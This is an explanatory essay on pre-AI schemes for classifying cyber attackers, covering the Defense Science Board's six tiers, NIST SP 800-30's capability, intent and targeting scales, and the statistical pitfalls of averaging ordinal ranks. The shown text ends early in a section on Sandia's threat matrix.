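# How cybersecurity ranked and classified attackers before frontier AI

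## What it means to classify or rank an attacker

In cybersecurity, a threat actor is a person, group or organisation that attacks computer systems. The term covers a teenager guessing passwords, a gang that encrypts hospital records for ransom, and a foreign intelligence service. Some standards use "threat agent" or "adversarial threat source" for the same thing. Governments, standards bodies, security companies and academics have all built schemes for sorting threat actors, mostly because no organisation can afford every defence and each has to decide which attackers to prepare for.

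These schemes go by overlapping names (threat taxonomy, threat model, adversary tiers), and the terms within them are also inconsistent. Launius (2020), in *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, found no authoritative source for threat terms, only competing glossaries. The glossary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiles from government publications lists several meanings for "threat source". It is usually an "intent and method" aimed at a weakness, but one publication defines it as any circumstance or event that could do harm, and another as a malicious person or an unavoidable situation such as a natural disaster. Because methods, events and people are different sorts of thing, a scheme for sorting one will not sort the others.

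### Basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's rules forbid, whether or not anybody wrote the rules down. This is roughly the definition in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder et al., 2021). An exploit is a technique, in computing often a piece of code, that takes advantage of the weakness. In a house, a back door whose latch does not catch is a vulnerability, and sliding the latch open with a plastic card is an exploit. Most publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have no public exploit code, according to the same paper.

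A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not yet fixed. Everyone who uses the software is exposed, however careful they are. Once the vendor releases a fix, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. Finding zero-days takes skill and time, so rankings of attackers, including the US Defense Science Board's six tiers of 2013, give a lot of weight to who can find them.

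Phishing is a deceptive message that gets a person to hand something over or let the attacker in, such as an email that looks like it came from a bank and asks the customer to "confirm" a password. Malware is malicious code. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for sharing threat information between security teams, generally uses the term for a program that someone inserts into a system, usually covertly, to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of what is on it. For example, a free game that also records every password typed on the computer is malware.

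In a supply chain attack, the attacker reaches the target through something the target buys. Compromising one supplier can give the attacker access to many of its customers. An insider has or had authorised access to an organisation's systems and misuses it, on purpose or by mistake. A nurse who looks up a neighbour's medical record is an insider, and so is a colleague who accidentally emails that record to the wrong address.

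Attribution means working out who is behind an attack, and it happens in stages. Security analysts first group intrusions that share tools, infrastructure or behaviour into a set called an activity cluster, much as police can link five burglaries by matching boot prints long before they know who wore the boots. Analysts often stop at this stage, and the people behind a cluster may stay unknown for years.

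### What there is to measure

*Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes an adversary by its characteristics and its behaviours. The characteristics are capability, intent and targeting. Behaviours are what the adversary does on the network, such as which malware it installs, in what order it works and how it delivers an exploit.

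Capability is what an attacker can do with its skill, money, people, time and access. Intent is what it wants to achieve and how much risk it will accept. Bodeau and colleagues break intent down into the effect the attacker wants on the computers (such as deleting data), its purpose outside the computers (often money), and the trade-offs it makes over risk. Targeting is how narrowly the attacker aims at one particular organisation rather than any vulnerable one.

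An attacker's skill, resources and interest in a particular target vary independently. A former employee with a grudge may have little skill and care about only one company. A ransomware gang can be quite skilled and not care which company pays. A large intelligence service outclasses both but will probably never take an interest in a chain of bakeries. Anyone who gives each of these attackers a single score has to decide, explicitly or implicitly, how much weight to give motivation relative to resources.

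Evidence is also a problem, because defenders have to infer an attacker's characteristics from the behaviour they observe. That behaviour shows only a minimum level of capability. An attacker who got in with a phishing email may have had a zero-day exploit in reserve and seen no reason to use it.

This is one reason to distinguish the actor from the operation. An operation is one attack effort with its own budget, staff and duration, and the same actor can run large and small ones. Ranking the actor therefore overstates the danger of its small operations. But a small operation doesn't show everything the actor can do, so ranking the operation may understate what the actor could do next time.

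The exchange format from OASIS Open has separate records for threat actors, campaigns and intrusion sets. Threat actors are "actual individuals, groups, or organizations", according to pkg.go.dev's *threatactor* documentation, which reproduces the standard's wording. A campaign is a set of attacks over a period of time against particular targets and for some objective, which comes close to an operation in the sense used here. An intrusion set falls between the two and is a body of behaviour and resources that analysts believe a single organisation directs. Analysts can assign new activity to an intrusion set without knowing who the actors are, and the same actors can move from one intrusion set to another. A named "group" in a news story might therefore correspond to any of the three.

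### Four things called a threat taxonomy

CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon team that coordinates responses to software flaws, argues in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* that anyone designing a scheme for scoring vulnerabilities must be clear about whose decisions it will serve, since the people who write software and the people who install it make different choices. The same is true of schemes for classifying attackers. At least four kinds of scheme are called threat taxonomies, and each suits a different person's decision.

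A planner can use a scale that ranks attackers by capability to decide how strong an attacker the defences should withstand. These scales run from people who use tools written by others up to states that can spend years on a single target. The planner picks a level and buys defences to match.

A risk assessor starts from the organisation and asks who might have a reason to attack it. Assessors usually work from an unordered list of actor types, such as criminals, activists, states, insiders and competitors. Such a list can leave out relevant attackers. Bodeau and colleagues give the example of a handbook from the US bank regulators' joint council, which describes threat agents as internal or external, with differing capabilities and motivations, but does not consider nation states. A bank relying only on that handbook would leave out of its assessment any government that wanted to damage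 it for national security reasons.

An incident responder, who arrives after a break-in, needs to know whether anyone has seen the intruder before and, if so, what it tends to do next. Catalogues of named groups exist to answer this. They are rich in technical detail but inconsistent. Launius found little agreement between intelligence sources on what to call adversaries, their malware or their techniques. The catalogues also don't help planners much. Launius cites a 2017 industry survey in which budget and spending decisions came last among the uses of threat intelligence.

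An evaluator testing a product such as a smart card or firewall needs to know how much effort it would take to break it. An attack score, such as the "attack potential" points in the Common Criteria (an international standard for evaluating product security), measures that effort regardless of who the attacker is. The threat model in a Common Criteria evaluation therefore lists events that could happen to the product.

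How much detail is useful also depends on the audience. CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns for analysts, had 508 terms when Launius wrote. For a taxonomy that executives could use, he wanted no more than ten top-level categories. It is also hard for one scheme to serve every purpose. Bodeau and colleagues reviewed the existing frameworks for a programme that needed risk metrics, wargame scenarios and comparisons of security products. They concluded that none was sufficient and built a new one from parts of existing frameworks.

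### Labels, ranks and arithmetic

The numbers in these schemes do not all mean the same kind of thing. The standard vocabulary for the difference comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). The paper defines measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and sorts scales by what the rule preserves.

On a nominal scale, numerals are only names. Stevens gives the example of football shirts, where player 10 is not twice player 5 and two players could permanently swap numbers without losing any information. A list of actor types is nominal, even if its rows are numbered. On an ordinal scale, the numerals show order but not distance. Stevens cites the hardness of minerals, where diamond is 10 and corundum is 9, although the gap between them is far wider than the gap between 9 and 8. Tiers of attackers are also ordinal, so tier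 4 is above tier 3, but the numerals don't show by how much. A budget in dollars is on what Stevens calls a ratio scale, where $2 million is twice $1 million, but sorting budgets into five tiers loses that information.

The trouble starts when someone does arithmetic on the ranks. Suppose that three attackers went after company A last year, two from tier 1 and one from tier 5 of some five-tier scale, while all three of company B's attackers came from tier 2. Which company faced the stronger attackers on average? The answer depends on what the designers of the scale happened to print on the rungs:

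| Numerals on the five rungs | Mean for A | Mean for B | Median for A | Median for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.33 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Both sets of numerals put the rungs in the same order, so they are equally good as ordinal scales. Yet A comes out worse off with the first set and B with the second, although the attackers are the same. An ordinal scale *s* requires only that *s*(*i*) > *s*(*j*) exactly when *i* outranks *j*, and this remains true when any increasing function *f* is applied to all the values. Applying *f* can reverse a comparison of means but not a comparison of medians, at least for an odd number of attackers.

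Adding tier numbers fails for the same reason (two attackers from tier 2 do not add up to one from tier 4). So does multiplying ratings, which many security risk registers do. Jack Jones, who created a rival method that estimates risk in quantities, says in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”* that multiplying an ordinal rating of an asset's importance by an ordinal rating of its vulnerability cannot give a valid result. Jones has a method to promote, but he is right about the mathematics.

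Stevens himself was relaxed about the ban on averaging ranks. He thought such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal, but he granted that psychologists often got fruitful results from them. Many statisticians have gone further. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that choosing statistics by scale type does not work in practice, because whether a calculation means anything depends on the question it is meant to answer. They retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord, in which first-year students complain that a professor has sold them football shirts with unusually low numbers, and a statistician rightly averages the shirt numbers to test the complaint.

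Arithmetic on the numerals could settle the students' complaint because they were complaining about the numerals themselves, but nobody defending a network cares about the numerals. Part of the objection still holds, because a person who averages tiers needs some evidence that the steps between them are roughly equal, or that the average predicts something.

That evidence can be hard to find even for a widely used scheme. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, using a formula that combines several graded judgements. Spring and colleagues object that the body behind the standard never justified the formula, either formally or empirically, and that analysts do not interpret its elements consistently. NIST (2022) evaluated the formula against the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. That is a reasonable check on whether the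 formula does what they want, but not on whether they are right about severity. The labels are also less reliable near their boundaries. The designers of CVSS aimed for accuracy within half a point, and the line between "high" and "critical" is at 9.0. CERT/CC therefore estimates that a flaw scoring 8.9, which is labelled only as high, is about 60% likely to be high and 40% likely to be critical.

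### One intrusion, recorded four ways

In an invented case, an accounts clerk at a company that makes hearing aids gets an email that appears to come from a courier and types her password into a fake page. The intruder logs in as her and exploits a flaw in the file server that the company never patched, though the vendor had released a fix four months earlier. The intruder then installs malware that responders have already found at two other manufacturers, copies the design files over three weeks, and never demands a ransom.

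- On an ordered scale of capability, the planner enters a low tier. The intruder used phishing and a known flaw, and showed no sign of a zero-day.
- On a list of actor types, the risk assessor writes "industrial spy", and then hesitates over whether that means a competitor or a state.
- In a catalogue of named groups, the responder files the intrusion with the two earlier ones as a single activity cluster, actor unknown.
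- On a score for the attack, the evaluator gives the break-in to the unpatched server very few points, since it took little time and ordinary skill.

A low tier is good news for the planner because it means the opponent is weak, but a low score from the evaluator is bad news because it means the server, as the company ran it, was easy to break.

Suppose that in June investigators trace the cluster to a foreign intelligence service. The risk assessor changes "industrial spy" to "state", and the responder adds a name to the file. The evaluator changes nothing, because the server was just as easy to break into whoever the attacker was. The planner keeps the low tier if the scale ranks operations, but moves the same three weeks of phishing and copying to somewhere near the top if it ranks actors.

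## The Defense Science Board's six tiers of 2013

The Defense Science Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. In May 2011 William Lynn, the Deputy Secretary, asked the board how to measure whether military systems would keep working under cyber attack, and how to make them more resilient. The resulting report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), ranks attackers in six tiers.

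James Gosler and Lewis Von Thaer co-chaired the 24-person task force that did the work. In their letter to the Defense Science Board's chairman, they describe an 18-month study with more than 50 briefings from the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories. They also admit that they did not find the measure Lynn wanted. Nobody could determine or predict how resilient a given system was. This is difficult partly because the harm from tampering is not proportional to its extent. Changing a few bits in a weapon's fire-control software can make the weapon useless, while changing millions of bits in a less critical program may have little effect.

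The task force held that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and it split threat into what adversaries intend and what they can do. In principle, the tiers describe only what adversaries can do.

### Six tiers in three pairs

In wording that the STIX exchange format later reused, the Defense Science Board defined the tiers roughly as follows:

| Tier | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
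| I | People who rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack |
| II | More experienced people who can develop their own tools, working from publicly known vulnerabilities |
| III | People who discover and use unknown malicious code, are adept at installing rootkits (malware that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system), and target executives and other key users to steal data and sell it to other criminals |
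| IV | Criminals or states with organised, well-funded teams of professionals who discover new vulnerabilities and develop exploits |
| V | States that create vulnerabilities, either by influencing commercial products during design, development or manufacture, or by getting at them in the supply chain |
| VI | States that can combine cyber attack with all their other military and intelligence capabilities to achieve a specific political, military or economic outcome, and can do so at scale |

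The tiers form three pairs, based on how the attacker obtains vulnerabilities. Tiers I and II mostly exploit known flaws, Tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and Tiers V and VI can create them, even in well-protected systems. In the example of the house with the faulty back door, a Tier I burglar has heard from someone else that the latch doesn't catch. A Tier IV gang finds a weakness in the lock that the locksmith missed, and a Tier V state has someone at the lock factory build a weakness into the lock.

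Tiers I and II differ in skill, while Tiers III and IV differ mainly in scale, since Tier IV attackers work in larger and better organised teams. Scale also separates Tier V from Tier VI. The task force conceded that an attacker using Tier VI methods might eventually get into almost any target. But each operation is slow and expensive, because it can involve bribery, blackmail and physical access as well as software. A Tier VI state has the money, people and equipment to run many at once.

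The task force drew the tiers as a pyramid that narrows towards the top, where there are fewer attackers, and gave each tier a nominal cost of entry in dollars. The top two tiers require billions of dollars and years of work, which in 2013 limited them to a few countries such as the United States, China and Russia. At the other end, the Defense Science Board reports that attack toolkits sold for between $40 and $4,000 on web forums and the black market. A billion dollars is 250,000 times the price of the most expensive toolkit, but the tiers are numbered I to VI on an ordinal scale, which doesn't show the size of the gaps.

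### Problems with the definitions

In the same chapter, the Defense Science Board also describes three classes of attacker that do not quite match the three pairs. The lowest class relies on others for malicious code. The middle class can develop its own tools for publicly known flaws and discover new flaws. The highest class has the resources to create flaws. An attacker who writes tools for known flaws is in Tier II, and therefore in the bottom pair, but belongs to the middle class. This mismatch matters because the task force recommended treating the bottom and middle pairs differently.

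A worse problem is that Tier III's definition includes a motive. A hobbyist who works alone, finds zero-days and uses them to look around inside other people's networks is too skilled for Tier II and, without a team, cannot be in Tier IV. But if she never steals data to sell to criminals, she is not in Tier III either. Most readers would probably ignore the motive and place her in Tier III anyway. The phrase "unknown malicious code" is also a poor substitute for "unknown vulnerability", since new malware can exploit a flaw that the vendor fixed years ago.

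Tier V includes only states, yet the task force cites criminals' routine use of altered card readers in cash machines as evidence of how common hardware modification has become. Whether swapping a card reader counts as interfering with a product in the supply chain is debatable. A gang that bribed a worker at the card reader factory would clearly be doing so, for far less than a billion dollars, but the scale has no tier for such a gang.

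Restricting the top tiers to states also excludes gangs and terrorist groups from Tier V by definition, whatever they can do. The task force's strategy relies on the factual claim that no such group has top-tier capabilities, and the definition is not evidence for that.

### From phishing to Flame

The Defense Science Board illustrates its scale with examples of attacks. Phishing, which the task force defines as an email from an unknown source that contains malicious code, is a Tier I threat. Spear-phishing, where the malicious attachment appears to come from someone the recipient knows, is Tier II. The task force gives no example for Tier III, but it places Flame, a recently discovered and highly complex piece of malware, in Tier IV because it thought a well-funded professional team had most likely developed it.

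All of these are techniques or pieces of software, whereas the table defines tiers of people, so the examples don't always match the tiers. Tier II people can develop their own tools, but impersonating a colleague requires some knowledge of the target rather than tools. Spear-phishing therefore differs from phishing mostly in its targeting. The task force describes a test from April 2011 in which the chief information officer of a technology organisation sent about 2,000 employees a fake email about their taxes, apparently from the chief financial officer. Almost half of them clicked on the link. An outsider could have sent much the same message after looking up the chief financial officer's name.

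The other Tier IV example is Operation Buckshot Yankee, the Pentagon's code name for its response to a 2008 attack in which an infected flash drive carried malware into classified military networks. The rating really applies to the malware rather than the operation. *Cyberwar, cyberespionage and media manipulation*, a hostile blog post republished by GlobalSecurity.org, identifies the malware as Agent.btz, a worm that circulated worldwide. The post calls the Tier IV rating inflated and argues that the incident showed only that the military was no better than anyone else at keeping viruses out. It is careless in places, giving Stuxnet instead of Flame as the task force's Tier IV example, and much of it attacks the financial motives of the board's members.

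Still, the complaint about the rating is hard to dismiss. The task force justified it by the complexity of the software but didn't explain how complex software has to be to reach Tier IV. It also thought the infection probably began when a well-meaning service member broke the rules by moving a flash drive between unclassified and classified computers, so the severity of the incident is weak evidence of the attacker's tier.

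### Project GUNMAN

The task force's main example of the top tiers is Project GUNMAN, from the Cold War. The task force takes its account from a 2009 history that Sharon Maneki wrote for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. It also prepared classified versions of its findings, so the public may not have seen its best cases.

In the 1970s, US diplomats in the Soviet Union used the IBM Selectric, an advanced electric typewriter for its time. Soviet intelligence replaced the typewriter's comb support bar with a device that looked the same from the outside. The device transmitted nearly every keystroke in plain text to a nearby listening post. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen bugged typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad.

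The device contained integrated circuits of a design that NSA engineers had never seen. It sent its data in short bursts to evade American bug detectors, and it used parts of the typewriter as its antenna and power source. It was also designed to be easy to install and maintain. The Soviets did not need to hack anything to install it, because they had unfettered access to shipments at customs.

The Soviets also benefited from having planted so many microphones in US buildings that the Americans expected nothing else. Construction of a new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979, and the building contained so many listening devices that the United States eventually rejected it.

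The Americans learned of the typewriters only because an allied intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack tipped them off. Recovering the machines and finding the modification still took several months, with about 25 NSA engineers working six days a week and using X-rays. When an X-ray showed something odd, they debated whether it was a Soviet bug or a memory circuit that IBM had started putting into its typewriters. Working out how the device functioned took even longer.

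GUNMAN illustrates what it means to create a vulnerability. Soviet intelligence modified the typewriters' hardware, so IBM had no flaw to fix and the typists could not have prevented the attack by being careful. The case is less useful for telling Tier V from Tier VI. The task force calls it a Tier V–VI threat in one place and a Tier VI exploitation in another. The modified hardware fits Tier V, and the mixture of engineering, physical access and ordinary spying fits Tier VI. But Tier VI also requires the capacity to run many such operations at once, and sixteen typewriters at two sites are not enough evidence of that. An analyst would also have to know what else Soviet intelligence was doing at the time.

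The task force also called GUNMAN a "[then] high-tier exploitation", acknowledging that the tiers shift as technology spreads. As a modern equivalent, it described a hypothetical attack in which someone opens a processor's packaging, replaces the silicon inside and closes it again. The chip passes every test and works normally until a trigger, such as a certain aircraft speed or geographic position, causes it to destroy itself, give wrong results or leak information. *Cyberwar, cyberespionage and media manipulation* mocks this as the "Subversive Chip of Cyber Doom". The task force considered it very feasible, and GUNMAN supports the narrower point that inspection can miss a well-disguised component for years.

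### Attackers who work below their tier

The Defense Science Board's two caveats about the scale limit what anyone can infer from an attack. Higher-tier attackers use the lowest-level method that will achieve their objective, which keeps their better techniques secret and lets them hide among the far more numerous low-tier attacks. The foreign intelligence service did this when it phished the accounts clerk at the hearing-aid company.

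Flame's Tier IV rating therefore doesn't rule out a Tier VI author. Separate ratings for the attacker and the attack would have been clearer. RAND's later categories for protecting AI models grade the operation.

The task force also acknowledged that its distinctions blur when states use non-state groups as proxies, as they sometimes do, because a middle-tier group may then gain access to higher-tier capabilities. It expected this especially in countries that separate the state from commercial life less strictly than the United States does. A group's usual tier may therefore be a poor guide to the capabilities it will use in its next operation.

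### What the tiers were for

The Defense Science Board recommended a different response to each pair of tiers. Good defences, properly run, can deal with Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, defending known vulnerabilities is not enough, so the military must also plan to limit the consequences of a successful attack. Full defence against Tiers V and VI is impossible, and the United States has to deter those attackers.

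The task force considered it neither feasible nor affordable to protect every military system against the strongest attackers. It wanted instead to protect the nuclear forces and a small set of conventional ones. For instance, the Air Force might choose 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds and keep them permanently separate, with their own isolated support. Together with offensive cyber capabilities, these conventional forces would give the president options short of a nuclear response.

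The rough cost estimates show why the task force wanted to be selective. Protecting the nuclear deterrent and the chosen conventional forces would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years. Better defences against the low and middle tiers would cost less than $50 million a year and take six to eighteen months. The task force also listed nine kinds of commercial security product, such as tools for managing mobile devices and analysing logs, and the tiers each addresses, none of them above Tier IV.

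The strategy assumes that the attackers who can do the most damage are also the easiest to deter. The task force expected deterrence to work only because a few states with much to lose held Tier V–VI capabilities, and because it was confident that the United States could identify who was behind an attack on that scale. It accepted that deterrence would not work on terrorist organisations and lone attackers, but it put them in the low and middle tiers, where defences can help. Neither deterrence nor defence would work against a terrorist group with top-tier capabilities. The caveat about proxies describes one way such a group could emerge, but the definition of Tier V excludes it.

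The deterrence argument is also much more convincing for catastrophic attacks than for espionage. The task force wrote that adversaries had infiltrated US systems for years, "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred". The Soviet Union bugged typewriters in the US embassy even though the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons. Threatening serious retaliation over stolen documents is not very credible, and the thief may hope to go unnoticed.

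The task force's more useful proposals against spying were better intelligence about foreign cyber programmes (a tip-off exposed GUNMAN) and defences that make it harder to move data around unnoticed. Such defences would not stop a Tier VI state, but could reduce the number of operations it can carry out. Gosler later co-chaired, with James Miller, the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence*, a two-year study of the requirements for deterring costly intrusions as well as attacks.

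### Red teams and the trouble with testing

The Defense Science Board's most striking evidence is about the lowest tiers. Red teams, whose members play the attacker in military exercises, always penetrated the Department of Defense's networks with Tier I and II methods, including tools that anyone can download. Small teams working for a short time typically caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyber attack. In one case, the same person let the red team in through the same known weakness two years in a row, and in the second year complained to the testers about the first year's lapse.

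Red teams are professionals, and a beginner with the same simple tools would probably do worse. Even so, their record weakens the link between an attacker's tier and the chance of a break-in. If Tier I methods nearly always work, a Tier IV attacker can hardly have a better chance of getting in. The higher tiers would have an advantage mainly in what they could do afterwards and how long they could go unnoticed. Tiers would be of little use in predicting who could get in until an organisation had fixed its basic security.

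The task force advised against writing the tiers into contracts, for example by requiring a new system to withstand Tier IV. To certify a system against Tiers III and IV, testers would have to show that it is protected against vulnerabilities nobody has discovered yet, which they cannot do. The task force preferred requirements that testers can check, such as a working backup communications path.

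I think this advice is right, but the task force did not follow it consistently. Its first recommendation was that US Strategic Command ensure the nuclear forces and their communications stay available during a full-spectrum attack from Tiers V and VI, and no test can certify that either.

The task force also proposed tracking the realism of exercises by averaging the sophistication of the simulated attackers across all red-team exercises and war games in a period. If sophistication means the tier number, this measure averages ranks and hides the extremes. A year with five Tier I exercises and one Tier VI exercise averages about 1.8, as does a year with one Tier I exercise and five Tier II exercises, but only the first year includes practice against the attackers the task force feared most.

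## NIST SP 800-30 and scales that keep the dimensions apart

The Defense Science Board's scale combines everything about an attacker into a single tier. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually called SP 800-30, instead has separate scales for capability, intent and targeting. It also covers accidents, equipment failures and floods. A working group from civilian agencies, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies wrote it for federal computer systems, and NIST encourages companies to use it too.

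The guide is Revision 1 of NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), which NIST withdrew when the revision came out. Revision 1 was still current in March 2026, when NIST listed it as final with no successor.

NIST offers all the scales as examples that organisations can alter or ignore, so two risk assessments that both follow SP 800-30 may have used different tables.

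NIST's risk publications use "tier" to mean a layer of the organisation that is assessing its risks. Tier 1 is the organisation as a whole, Tier 2 is its missions and business processes, and Tier 3 is its individual computer systems. A Tier 1 risk assessment is therefore for senior management and is unrelated to the Defense Science Board's Tier I attackers.

### Four types of threat source

NIST sorts everything that could cause harm into four types of "threat source":

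| Type | What it covers | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers | Individual (outsider, insider, trusted insider, privileged insider); group (ad hoc, established); organisation (competitor, supplier, partner, customer); nation-state |
| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | User; privileged user or administrator |
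| Structural | Failures of equipment or software, for example through ageing | IT equipment; environmental controls, such as cooling; software |
| Environmental | Disasters and infrastructure failures outside the organisation's control | Natural or man-made disaster; unusual natural event, such as sunspots; telecommunications or power outage |

The four types of threat source form a nominal scale in Stevens's sense, and NIST also describes them as nominal. The type determines what the assessor rates next. The assessor rates an adversarial source on capability, intent and targeting, and the other three types only on how much of the organisation's computing they could affect.

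NIST includes all four because the same event can have very different causes. A server might go offline because an outsider flooded it with traffic, a malicious administrator switched it off, an honest administrator made a mistake, the hardware failed, or the power was cut. A company that thinks only about attackers will miss the last three causes.

The adversarial branch classifies attackers by how they are organised and how they relate to the victim. Criminals, activists and terrorists do not appear in it, because those labels describe motives. A ransomware gang is presumably an "established group". The four subtypes of "organisation" all compete with the victim or do business with it, so a firm that breaks into computers for paying clients has no obvious category.

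The boundary between the types can also be unclear. NIST lists bombing as a man-made disaster, under environmental sources. But an activist who bombs a data centre to put a company out of business is exploiting the company's dependence on computers, which is how NIST defines an adversarial source. An assessor who classifies the bombing as environmental will estimate how much equipment it could destroy but won't consider who might want to carry it out.

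### The three scales

Each scale has five steps. NIST gives each step a name and two numerical versions, which it calls semi-quantitative:

| | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 0–4 | 5–20 | 21–79 | 80–95 | 96–100 |
| Score out of 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The descriptions of the top and bottom steps are roughly as follows:

| Scale | Very high | Very low |
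|---|---|---|
| Capability | Has "a very sophisticated level of expertise" and ample resources, and can create opportunities for multiple successful, continuous and coordinated attacks | Has "very limited resources, expertise, and opportunities to support a successful attack" |
| Intent | Seeks to "undermine, severely impede, or destroy" a core mission, business function, programme or enterprise from inside its systems, and worries about revealing its methods only if that would stop it reaching its goals | Seeks to take over, disrupt or deface the organisation's computing resources, and does not care about detection |
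| Targeting | Uses what it learned from reconnaissance and earlier attacks to pursue a specific organisation persistently, down to particular employees, suppliers or partners | "May or may not target any specific organizations or classes of organizations" |

Although the attacker gets three separate ratings, each scale still bundles several things together. Each step of the capability scale pairs a level of expertise with similar levels of resources and opportunities, so a brilliant programmer with no money and no helpers does not fit any step well. The scale also refers to "successful" attacks, and whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the target. The same gang might manage multiple successful attacks on small-town libraries and none on a large bank.

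The intent scale combines the harm an attacker wants to do with its wish to stay hidden, but the two do not rise together. Attackers at the bottom two levels do not care about detection, those at "moderate" are concerned about it, and those at "high" are very concerned. Those at "very high" are concerned only if exposure would spoil the plan. The scale describes saboteurs reasonably well but is hard to apply to anyone else. A spy who quietly copies documents for ten years but never plans to disrupt anything is only "moderate", while an attacker who wants to ruin a company may be "very high". The scale also leaves out money, the most common motive in ordinary crime.

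### From three ratings to a level of risk

Suppose a risk assessor at the hearing-aid company had used NIST's tables a year before the break-in. The event to assess is that, within twelve months, a foreign intelligence service phishes an employee, exploits an unpatched server and copies the design files.

| Step | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | The service has sophisticated expertise and significant resources |
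| Intent | Moderate | It wants specific sensitive information and would rather not be noticed |
| Targeting | Low | It is interested in a class of manufacturers and takes whichever are easy |
| Likelihood that it starts the attack | Moderate | The assessor thinks this "somewhat likely" |
| Likelihood that the attack, once started, does harm | High | The server has a known flaw and staff are easy to deceive |
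| Overall likelihood | Moderate | NIST's table, for moderate combined with high |
| Impact | High | A rival with the designs could cause a major financial loss |
| Risk | Moderate | NIST's table, for moderate likelihood and high impact |

Only the overall likelihood and the final risk come from a lookup table. The assessor judges the other six values, including the likelihood that the attack starts. NIST gives no formula for deriving that likelihood from the ratings of capability, intent and targeting. It asks for a score based on the available evidence, experience and expert judgement.

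NIST does not expect attackers to start attacks that they know are beyond their capability or that they do not think will achieve their objectives. It also does not expect attacks from adversaries who "are not actively targeting specific organizations" or their functions. This last assumption is bad advice if an assessor takes it literally. Criminals who send the same phishing email to a million addresses are not targeting anyone in particular, but they have started an attack on every company that receives it.

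In the example, the assessor might follow this guidance and lower the likelihood that the attack is started from moderate to low, because the service's targeting is low. The risk would still be moderate, since NIST's table gives the same overall likelihood for low with high as for moderate with high. But if a colleague rated the likelihood of a start one level higher, as "highly likely" rather than "somewhat likely", the overall likelihood and the risk would both be high.

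Organisations can also replace the table for overall likelihood with their own rule. NIST's suggestions include taking the larger of the two ratings, the smaller, either one alone, or a weighted average. The hearing-aid company's risk is high if it uses the larger rating and moderate if it uses the smaller. Its two scores out of ten are 5 and 8, and their equally weighted average, 6.5, is not one of the scale's five values.

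According to NIST, the choice of rule depends partly on the organisation's attitude to risk. This seems like a mistake. A cautious organisation has good reason to spend more on preventing a somewhat likely event, but its caution does not make the event any likelier. If it builds caution into its likelihood estimate and again into its decision about which risks to accept, it counts the same preference twice.

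### What the arithmetic hides

The table for overall likelihood is odd if the ratings stand for probabilities. For harm to occur, the attacker has to start the attack (*A*) and the attack has to succeed (*B*). The probability of both is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*),

which can never be larger than either factor. Yet in 14 of the table's 25 cells, the overall rating is higher than the lower of the two ratings that went into it. For example, an attack that is "highly unlikely" to start but almost certain to do harm gets an overall likelihood of low, one step above very low.

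Repeated attempts could explain some of these cells. If an attacker tries twenty times and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So an attack that is almost certain to start repeatedly may well do harm even when each attempt will probably fail. Repetition does not explain the example of the attack that is unlikely to start at all. NIST's more general defence is that its likelihoods are scores rather than likelihoods in the strict statistical sense. In that case, an overall "moderate" is not an estimate of how often the event will happen.

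The final table loses information in a different way. Its rows for high and very high likelihood are identical, so any work the assessor did to distinguish them is wasted. NIST also intentionally rates the risk no higher than the impact for most combinations. A serious event that is almost certain therefore gets the same "moderate" as one that is only somewhat likely, although a manager would probably want to deal with the almost certain one first.

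The numbers make the scales look more precise than they are. "Moderate" covers 59 of the 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100, while "very high" covers five. A score of 79 gets the same label as 21 but a different label from 80. A score of 95 is "high" on the capability scale but "very high" in another set of ranges that NIST uses as an illustration elsewhere in the guide.

NIST warns that risk assessments "are often not precise instruments of measurement", that experts may reach significantly different results unless the steps are clearly defined, and that a borderline score can change which risks come first. It recommends writing down the reasons for each rating. It also expects many risks to end up with similar scores, in which case the scores alone do not set an organisation's priorities. It suggests separating these risks by asking about immediate and future harm, repeated losses, and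 whether one event would make others more likely.

The worksheet for attackers keeps the three original ratings in columns beside the final risk rating. A reader who doubts a "moderate" risk can check those columns and find, for example, a capable attacker with limited interest in the company. Much of this advantage is lost if the assessor copies only the final risk rating into a presentation for the board.

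### Sandia's generic threat matrix

In *Categorizing Threat*, published five years before Revision 1, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had tried to combine separate attributes with a single rank. They wanted to help intelligence agencies warn power companies about attackers whose details were classified. An agency could give an attacker's level without naming the attacker.

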